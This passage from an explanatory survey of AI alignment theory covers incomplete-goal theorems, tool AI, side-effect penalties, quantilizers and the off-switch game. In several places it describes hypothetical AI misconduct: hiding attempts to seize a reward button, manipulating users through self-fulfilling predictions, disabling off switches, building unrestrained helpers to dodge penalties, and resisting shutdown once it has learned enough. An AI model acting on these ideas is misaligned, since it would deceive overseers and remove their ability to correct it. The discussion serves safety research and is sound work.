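Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the difficulty. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, but a player who defects alone gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. A program plays against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always earns it more, so both programs defect and get $1 each. But two copies of the same program must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes were $3 each or $1 each, and they should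 have cooperated. A good theory of prediction has to account for this link even though neither program can affect the other. It also has to cover an opponent that runs the same procedure in another programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Another problem is that a reasoner can know exactly how a machine works without knowing what it will do. For example, someone with the full plan of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes might still be unable to work out which chute the ball will land in. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A larger computer wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because no computer inside the world can simulate the whole world in full detail, itself included. It will always have to estimate the results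 of calculations it hasn't finished.

To rank its predictions, the computer has to recognise diamond in them. It can look for carbon atoms as long as its model consists of atoms. But it may discover that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later that these are disturbances in quantum fields. Its definition then no longer matches anything in its model. People can handle such discoveries because they start with familiar things such as rocks and add finer levels of description as they learn. Jewellers, for example, could still identify diamonds after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Soares knew of no algorithm that could do the same, even slowly.

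A supervisor could avoid the problem by pressing a reward button whenever the computer made diamond. But then the computer, like AIXI, would have a reason to seize control of its reward. Punishing its attempts would only teach it to hide them until it was strong enough to succeed.

One reader of Soares's post thought that the ranking problem came from taking AIXI as the starting point. With unlimited computing power, AIXI can replace every other description of the world with a single true one at the lowest level. Real reasoners lack the power to do this, so they keep several models and use the most detailed only when the extra precision is worth the time. They must keep the models connected, so that "carbon" in one corresponds to the right pattern of particles in another. The reader expected AI developers to solve this problem anyway, because no general AI would work without a solution.

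Later AI systems partly support this. A large language model can discuss diamond as a gemstone, a lattice of carbon atoms or a quantum system, although nobody gave it an algorithm for relating these descriptions. But Soares's computer would search through an enormous number of possible futures for the one with the highest score. Even if it recognised diamond correctly in every ordinary case, the highest-scoring future might contain something strange instead of diamond.

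### When nearly right is not good enough

A real computer does exactly what a Turing machine would do until it runs out of memory. The program then usually stops with an error, so the user knows something is wrong. Chess programs only approximate Shannon's ideal player, but slightly better estimates usually lead to slightly better play. The same may not be true of approximate goals, because an AI that searches hard for high scores is likely to find the places where the score is wrong.

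Suppose an AI on a space station divides 100 kilowatts among heating, water, lamps for growing food, and the air supply, but its designers forgot to include air in its goal. The crew needs all four to survive, so let the value of a division be the product of the four amounts, which is zero if any of them is zero. The AI's score is the product of only the amounts for heating, water, and lamps. It starts with 10 kilowatts for each of those three and 70 for air, and gradually moves power to wherever it raises the score.

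| Heating, water and lamps (each) | Air | AI's score | Value to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 8,000 | 320,000 |
| 25 | 25 | 15,625 | 390,625 |
| 30 | 10 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 33 | 1 | 35,937 | 35,937 |
| 33⅓ | 0 | 37,037 | 0 |

At first the AI helps. The station was spending too much on air, and cutting back raises the value to the crew more than fivefold. Designers who tested only a weak version of the AI would see its score and the crew's welfare rise together. A stronger version keeps cutting until nobody can breathe, and its score still rises at every step.

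Some omissions do less harm. Suppose the AI instead divides 100 hours of broadcasting between films, music, sport and comedy, and the value of each is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best division is 25 hours each, for a total value of 20. An AI that ignores comedy gives the others 33⅓ hours each, which reduces the total to about 17.3, so viewers lose only about 13% of the value.

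*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal must lead to disaster. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but the AI's proxy, the measurable goal that stands in for what people want, includes only J of them, where J < L. People prefer more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

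Their first theorem states that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention, and improve its score, so it would not have settled yet.

An attribute at its minimum may do little harm, as with comedy. Under the second theorem, the harm has no limit if, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Compact here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at u or above. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails for some u, someone can construct an incomplete proxy that the AI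 could optimise fully while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

One example of the model is a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its proxy adds up only revenue and engagement. Optimising this proxy takes the site to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. This is worse than doing nothing but far from catastrophic, because the damage stops when the neglected attributes reach zero.

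One concern in NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how well the paper's results apply to real settings. The main theorems assume that the AI's goal never changes and that the AI never stops optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they keep updating the goal while the AI works. Their result is therefore a warning against giving an AI an incomplete goal and leaving it alone. The designers of a strongly Friendly AI would be doing this if they got its goal slightly wrong.

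A goal can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers an AI that learns what people want from their choices. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI that can't tell which is true may treat eating vegetables as an end when it is only Alice's means to health.

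Their main example has three states, which could represent a holiday. Suppose Alice waits at home for an average of 98 days, spends one day at the airport, and then has one day of holiday. A day at home is worth 0 to her, a day at the airport −1 and a day of holiday 1,000, so the cycle gives her 999 points in 100 days, or about 10 a day. The AI sees that she keeps choosing to go to the airport and wrongly values a day there at 50. By the AI's values, repeating the cycle is worth 10.5 a day, but keeping Alice at the airport forever is worth 50 a day, so it keeps her there. She then gets −1 a day, the worst possible average, because the AI misjudged the airport by 51 points, about 5% of the value of the holiday.

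Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example even a slight confusion of means with ends produces the worst outcome, if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. They leave a general theorem for later work, but expect the same failure in more complicated environments where the best states are rare and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic MIRI supported, has argued that some approximate goals are self-correcting. Even an AI with a vague understanding of its user can guess that the user doesn't want to be killed or manipulated and would rather be asked. If it acts on that guess, the user can correct its other mistakes. The theorems don't contradict this, because they are about an AI that pursues a fixed goal without asking anyone. The analogy with Turing machines therefore fails for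 an AI with a fixed goal but may hold for one that people can correct, provided its preference for being corrected survives strong optimisation.

### An ideal that nobody has defined

Engineers used Turing's machine as a guide after he had defined it, and Shannon began with the exact rules of chess. Nobody has defined a Friendly AI this well. Soares and Fallenstein treat defining it as part of the work. They argue that to trust an AI, engineers must understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why its design should solve it. Engineers can't explain a design before it exists, but they can start defining the problem.

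Soares took encouragement from the history of probability. For hundreds of years, people trying to make their ideas about chance precise ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations in 1933. But insurers had used probability successfully long before then. Critics of MIRI made a similar point about computers. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing's paper, and Konrad Zuse built an early working one for practical purposes, perhaps without knowing of Turing's work.

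Both histories suggest that people can use an ideal as a guide before anyone has formalised it, if they agree on enough examples. Everyone expected a fair die to land on six about a sixth of the time, and could reject a theory that predicted something else. People have similar test cases for catastrophe, since any definition of safety that allows everyone to be killed is plainly wrong, but they have far fewer for the best feasible outcome. If a definition of strong Friendliness implied that a surprising outcome was best, the people who proposed it might not be able to tell whether they had made a discovery or a mistake.

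### Testing and the race to build AI

Other critics doubted that theory would be enough even if it succeeded. In the 2012 critique reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when their makers get no feedback. He wrote that switching on an all-powerful AI after checking only the argument for its safety would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to contain errors or to define security wrongly. Karnofsky added that an AI's model of the world might have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed the world a great deal.

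Readers replied that nobody had proposed skipping testing, and that a team that didn't try to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly build an Unfriendly one. Another reader feared that a failed attempt could be worse than none. An AI that had never learned human values might kill everyone, but one that had learned them with a single sign reversed might deliberately create what people most want to avoid. Karnofsky's objection is a good reason not to rely on theory alone, but a weaker reason not to develop any. He used it mainly to argue for building AI tools rather than independent agents.

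In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI, the Singularity Institute, was MIRI's earlier name), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala thought the theorists would be too late, because a team willing to use any method that worked would build general AI before a team that insisted on proofs. They concluded that somebody should be finding imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. If these figures are right, the modest plan succeeds 16% of the time and the ambitious one 10%. They added that even a design with a proof would involve compromises when engineers built it, so it would need the same backup measures.

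Yudkowsky answered that he had never aimed for perfect safety. He thought that people who believed their methods had a 40% chance of working were usually wrong. He argued that only people who hold themselves to a higher standard will look closely enough to notice problems such as small risks adding up over many rewrites. If the 40% safety in Fox and Sotala's plan were really 1%, the plan would succeed only 0.4% of the time. But nobody had measured any of these probabilities, and the theorists could have been just as wrong about their 10%.

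They disagreed less about backup measures. Yudkowsky accepted that an alarm might detect an AI that had started looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought the programmers should then abandon the design rather than fix the fault and carry on as if the AI were safe again.

### Theory that ignores the cost of computing

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik objects that theorems about Turing machines are of little help in predicting what general AI will look like. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who considers coping with limited time and memory central to intelligence and thinks general AI would be trivial without those limits. If Goertzel is right, a theory that assumes unlimited time and memory leaves out most of what it is meant to explain.

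Yudkowsky replied in 2016, as he did for AIXI, that other people can show a precise idea to be wrong but not a vague one. This is a good defence of the method as a way of finding mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mistakes it finds are the ones that will matter in a real system. Tomasik was glad that someone was doing MIRI's work, and noted that auction theory has earned governments billions of dollars, but he would have put more money into rough solutions.

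The commenter Jacob Cannell made a related criticism of MIRI's approach, comparing AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-case approximations and judge them by experiment because the whole is too complicated to analyse. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their databases of ad hoc rules, before Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities and made a whole class of ad hoc methods obsolete. A reply in the thread pointed out that Pearl's networks had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing them nearly everywhere else. Developments since then have favoured Cannell's side on how people would build capable AI, but they don't settle whether people can make it safe without better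 theory, which was Soares's main concern.

Another critic complained that a theory that ignores practicalities is useless until nearly complete, and expected general AI within 10 to 15 years, before MIRI would have anything to offer. A MIRI researcher thought general AI was unlikely to come so soon, but admitted not knowing a good way to produce half-solutions. The complaint is too sweeping, because an unfinished theory can still supply useful concepts and reveal bad ideas. But a partial theory of strong Friendliness offers no partial guarantee of safety, because a proof that covers only an AI's beliefs leaves its decisions unconstrained.

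### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, estimated how useful this research would be. He used MIRI's name for it, "highly reliable agent design", and agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory in most of the ways MIRI claimed. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little else to go on. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

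One reason was that Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete formal description of an AI to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he counted this as much weaker evidence. Another reason was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether the reviewers had misunderstood an unfamiliar style, but thought most of their descriptions of the papers were accurate.

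Dewey was about 75% confident that research on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. A disastrous decision would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which people would endorse, and the AI could check with them when it was unsure. He still wanted someone to fund MIRI's work, because it was neglected and he thought a 10% chance of significant help was worth paying for.

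Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that researchers were already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. He didn't expect safe AI to be free of bugs or literally proved safe. He worried about early choices that look minor but are hard to undo, such as the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a string of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

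Dewey's estimate has held up well in one respect. He thought the theory would be least useful if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017, and today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from human writing and feedback. But training AI on human approval does not by itself solve the problem that Marklund and colleagues describe, because people approve of means as well as ends.

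### What the research produced

MIRI's researchers solved some of the problems they set themselves. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) counts seven research workshops by October 2014 and singles out a result by Christiano and colleagues. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't define which of its own sentences are true. Christiano's group found a way around this by giving sentences probabilities instead of definite truth values.

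The same year, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once after reading each other's code. Some cooperated when they could prove that their opponent would do the same, and no opponent could exploit them. This is progress on the problem of playing against a copy, though it covers one type of game and requires programs to see each other's code.

In 2016 MIRI introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The year before, Soares had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In an online Q&A, MIRI (2016) counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the five, and perhaps three. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the result important. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary work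 that led to it, though one of them called another MIRI result, about a logical system reasoning about itself, "an important milestone". MIRI's staff also said that they didn't generally think in terms of proving an AI Friendly. They considered it harder to work out what properties a safe AI should have than to verify them.

Some of MIRI's other proposals spread more widely. Dewey observed that university researchers had taken up its questions about how to specify values and how to build an AI that accepts correction, but had largely ignored its theory of ideal reasoning. Researchers adopted the ideas they could apply to limited systems.

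MIRI later became much more pessimistic. In December 2020 it announced that a line of research it had started in 2017, mostly unpublished and separate from its work on agent foundations, had largely failed. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky saw "no obvious winnable position". He thought that even if a handful of careful projects cooperated, someone else would build a dangerous AI between three months and two years later. This resembles Fox and Sotala's argument that less careful teams would win the race, but he drew a different conclusion. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities and parted with its agent-foundations team. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

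Much of the theory now comes from universities and independent researchers. It includes 2025 work by Demski, formerly of MIRI, and two colleagues on trust between an agent and its later self, and Nayebi's 2026 paper on human–AI agreement, but neither yields a design.

A 2025 result by John Wentworth and David Lorell bears directly on the diamond problem. They considered two reasoners that make the same predictions about the world but describe it internally in different terms, and found conditions under which a concept in one reasoner's description is guaranteed to have a counterpart in the other's. Roughly, the concept must account for how the parts of a system are related, and it must be recoverable from several of those parts separately. A diamond might qualify, since almost any piece of it reveals the same crystal structure. The theorem still applies if the conditions hold only approximately.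 But it is about finding diamond in a model, and doesn't show how to make an AI pursue it.

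## Partial frameworks for weak Friendliness

Designers who can't define everything people value can still restrict what an AI does. They could limit it to answering questions, penalise its side effects, stop it from searching too hard for the best plan, or make it accept correction. Researchers have worked out all four ideas in enough detail to show what each can guarantee and where it fails.

### Oracles and tools

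An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. An oracle asked about malaria could tell a health ministry where to send bed nets but couldn't send any itself, so people would have a chance to reject a bad plan.

In May 2012 Karnofsky proposed a version of this idea called tool AI, in an essay that LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky* lists as the most upvoted in the forum's history. His example, in the part reproduced as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.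 If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can replace "execute" with "explain". A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the usual idea of an oracle, which he took to be an agent that has its own goals and that people keep locked in a box. He argued that a tool has no goal it could advance by tricking its user.

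Yudkowsky had already responded to a similar proposal in *Dreams of Friendliness* in 2008. To answer a hard question, an AI has to decide what to learn, which methods to use, and which of countless possible answers to give, all of which is goal-directed search. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he illustrated the point with the Rubik's Cube. Nobody can solve it in the fewest moves by checking every sequence. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An AI that improved on human plans would have to do original research of this kind and write its own programs, so it would contain most of the machinery of an agent.

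The "explain" step is also harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check whether the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could tell the tool to choose whatever explanation gives its user the most accurate beliefs, but it could then meet that goal by making its predictions come true. In an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfills the prediction and eliminates the disease at no cost.

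Yudkowsky was right that good answers require search, but the risk of manipulation depends on what the AI is searching for. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of chess positions but had no incentive to distract Kasparov, because it scored only positions on the board. An oracle has an incentive to manipulate people only if its score depends on what they do after reading its answer.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove an oracle's reason to influence events through its predictions. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month. An oracle that gets points for accuracy could predict failure and frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, making the prediction come true. Under Armstrong's scheme, a machine hides a random 1% of the answers from everyone and scores the oracle only on those. Frightening depositors then earns no points, because nobody reads the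 answers that are scored. But the scheme works only for questions whose answers people will eventually learn. It can score a forecast of next year's malaria cases, but not a plan for ending malaria, because nobody can find out how well a hidden plan would have worked.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a modern relative of the oracle. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, and neither would have goals in the world. This design addresses Yudkowsky's objection directly, because the system would search for good explanations rather than outcomes.

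Even an honest oracle can give an answer that does harm when people act on it. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined a user who asks a tool for peace on earth, presses Enter to approve its plan, and two years later only crickets are left. Another predicted that tools wouldn't remain tools for long, because machines that act for themselves are faster and more capable. Developers have since put AI agents to work on software and scientific research, so anyone who still limits AI to tools is at a disadvantage.

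### Side effects

An AI that acts for itself might still be safe if it changed little besides what its users asked it to change, but nobody can list every side effect to avoid. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that doesn't need such a list. It discourages an AI from changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, reduces the AI's ability to achieve goals that require the vase.

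The AI's score for taking action a in situation s is

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the reward for the AI's main task.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do on the i-th auxiliary goal from then on, if it took action a first.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel across a room with a vase in the middle. Its three auxiliary goals are to display flowers, keep the floor clean and stack boxes.

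| Action | Reward | Flowers | Clean floor | Boxes | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2/30, or 0.07 |
| Go through the vase | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 17/30, or 0.57 |

With λ = 1, going round the vase scores 0.83 and going through it scores 0.43, so the robot goes round. If λ is below 0.2, the penalty is too weak and the robot breaks the vase. If λ is above 13.5, the robot never moves.

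The designers don't have to choose the auxiliary goals well. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. They concluded that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve many others, including the one the designers should have specified.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This should discourage an AI from acquiring money or computers it doesn't need, since these would help with nearly any goal. It should also discourage the AI from resisting shutdown. An AI that is switched off can't achieve anything, so escaping shutdown greatly increases what it can do.

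But the AI has to look far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the AI is still running, with each step worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the off switch now makes 250 points attainable. Doing nothing for one step leaves 249, because the AI could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only one point. An AI that considers several steps of inaction finds that it would be off by the end, so the penalty is large. In the experiments, the version that planned ahead passed all five tests. The version that compared single steps disabled its off switch, and an AI with no penalty failed three tests, one of them by bumping into a person.

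### What counts as doing nothing

The penalty compares each action with a baseline, and every baseline that Turner and colleagues considered has drawbacks. If the AI compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to prevent ordinary change, even the movement of a clock's hands. In one test, an AI with this baseline blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

The AI could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the AI had never acted. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the AI, so an intact vase counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. In the test, the AI collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

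Turner and colleagues therefore reset the comparison at every step, asking what would happen if the AI did nothing from that point on. This solves the vase problem but creates another. Once a robot surgeon has opened a patient, doing nothing means leaving the wound open. Closing the wound would save the patient's life, which changes how well the robot could achieve many goals, so the penalty discourages it from finishing the operation.

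Armstrong pointed out a loophole. The penalty measures only the AI's own abilities, so the AI might build a helper that pursues the main task without restraint while keeping the AI's abilities at the level they would have been anyway.

Even without loopholes, the penalty applies to good effects as well as bad ones. Saving 300,000 people a year from malaria would change what an AI could achieve on almost any goal that involves people. If λ is high enough to prevent every large disaster, it may well prevent the AI from saving these people too.

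Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with a more practical weakness, which is that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the auxiliary goals with any set of numerical scores, such as the ratings of smaller AI models, and adjust λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).

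Here ℓ is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, α is the highest acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each failure raises λ by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 successes to cancel one failure. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed α, even in a hostile environment, as long as a sufficiently cautious AI would be safe.

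This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can notice and survive, such as faulty computer code, but much less useful against catastrophe, because the AI becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

### Quantilizers

The space station's AI did harm only when it pushed its incomplete score close to the maximum, so an AI that deliberately stopped short might have left the crew some air. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by its own goal and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring action the person could take.

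Suppose a health official is equally likely to choose any of a million malaria plans. One of them would cause a catastrophe but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the AI's goal. An AI that maximises the score will choose this plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so its chance of choosing the catastrophic one is one in 10,000.

The general bound takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction q of the original probability and scales up what is left to add to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

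Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is one in a million under the trusted distribution and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01, or one in 10,000.

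The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous or what is wrong with the goal. The bound also holds no matter how well the AI ranks the actions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected cost in this way.

This bound may still be too high. One chance in 10,000 of killing 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, more than malaria causes in a year. To bring the risk down to one in a million with q = 0.01, the risk from the officials' own plans would have to be one in 100 million. And if the AI needs a plan so good that officials would produce it only once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion, which makes the bound too high to be useful.

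MIRI also warned that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular steps in a row, and an official has a 1% chance of taking each one. The official causes the catastrophe with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If each step makes up the top 1% of the options at that point, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time is certain to take all three. Designers can prevent this by having it choose a whole plan at once, but it can then produce only the kinds of plan that officials might produce from start to finish.

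The bound covers hidden costs but not hidden benefits. For example, officials might tend to choose plans that build clinics, which also treat other diseases. If the AI's goal mentions only malaria, the quantilizer may discard those plans. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the effects that the goal leaves out can be bad without limit but only moderately good. If they can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

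Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using deliberately wrong goals. For example, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward. An AI that maximised this score leaned and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Limiting the search therefore prevented the worst behaviour but didn't reliably make the AI better than the people it learned from.

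Quantilizers are easy to approximate with current AI. In *Explained simply quantilizers*, a commenter suggests sampling N actions from a trusted model and taking the best. No action can then become more than N times as likely as it was under the model, so N = 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. The same commenter notes that developers already penalise language models for drifting from an earlier version when training them on human feedback. That penalty only limits average drift, so a few actions can still become far more likely. Training an AI to be a quantilizer, rather than sampling from an existing model, remains an open problem, according to a comment in a discussion of risk-averse AI published by Forethought, a research organisation.

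The trusted distribution may be the quantilizer's weakest part. In practice it would be a model trained to imitate people, and its predictions of what people would do in unfamiliar situations are uncertain. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this uncertainty can undo the protection. A careful official might never release an untested gene drive, but a model trained without examples of officials facing that choice may give the release a probability of one in 1,000. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer could then release the gene drive every time.

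### The off-switch game

Corrigibility keeps people able to correct or stop an AI if something goes wrong, without limiting the AI's job or its search. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an AI that follows one goal until someone presses a button, then follows a different one, such as shutting itself down safely.

It is hard to make the AI leave the button alone. If it expects to score more under the first goal, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it expects to score more under the second, it has a reason to press the button itself. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to balance the two goals in a 2015 paper. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says the best they could achieve was an AI indifferent to whether the button was pressed. Such an AI would have no reason to keep the button working.

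Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the AI an incentive to keep its shutdown button. Their AI tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the AI believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

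- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a human who knows the action's true value, the human allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI can get at most 0 on its own, so it gains 6 by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. If such a human switches it off, the action would have been harmful, and the AI's objective is to avoid harm.

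Real people make mistakes. The next table gives the highest error rate at which the AI still does better by deferring, assuming the human makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability.

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Best value alone | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
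| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A confident AI will overrule anyone who isn't nearly perfect. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give a toddler travelling alone an off switch. But a superintelligence might see every human as a toddler, and it can be just as confident when it is wrong.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a very unsure AI would consult its users too often to be useful. Its designers therefore have to keep its uncertainty within a range that depends on how reliable its users are.

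*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the human's simple choice between allowing and stopping an action with a message to the AI about the human's preferences. The AI then chooses what to do. The human has no reason to lie, because the AI's goal is to satisfy those preferences. This models communication more realistically, but the AI still defers because of its uncertainty.

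### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The AI in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that a capable AI could do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it has learned everything it can about what they want, and then acting on that without asking anyone.

In the example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.6. If the AI could find out for certain whether the action is worth +10 or −20 by studying the human, it would get the full 6 on average and wouldn't need the off switch. It could also become hard to control before it finishes learning, because if it can predict that it will eventually stop deferring, it already has a reason to protect itself until then.

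If the AI's method of learning leads to the right values, this may be harmless, since the AI would then do what people really want. Defenders can add that good parents don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead. But people want an off switch in case the method is wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that believes people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is and would happily ask, but no answer would make it doubt that people want paperclips.

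Making the AI permanently uncertain doesn't help. If nothing it could observe would settle the question, it has no reason to consult people, and it will act on the average of the possibilities. Arbital's page concludes that the AI would need to believe its own reasoning about human values would go wrong even after it had considered all the evidence, including people's attempts to shut it down. As of 2017, nobody knew how to build that belief into an AI.

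The objection is convincing against an AI that defers only because it is uncertain, so one way forward is to give the AI a separate reason to accept shutdown.

### Newer designs for shutdown

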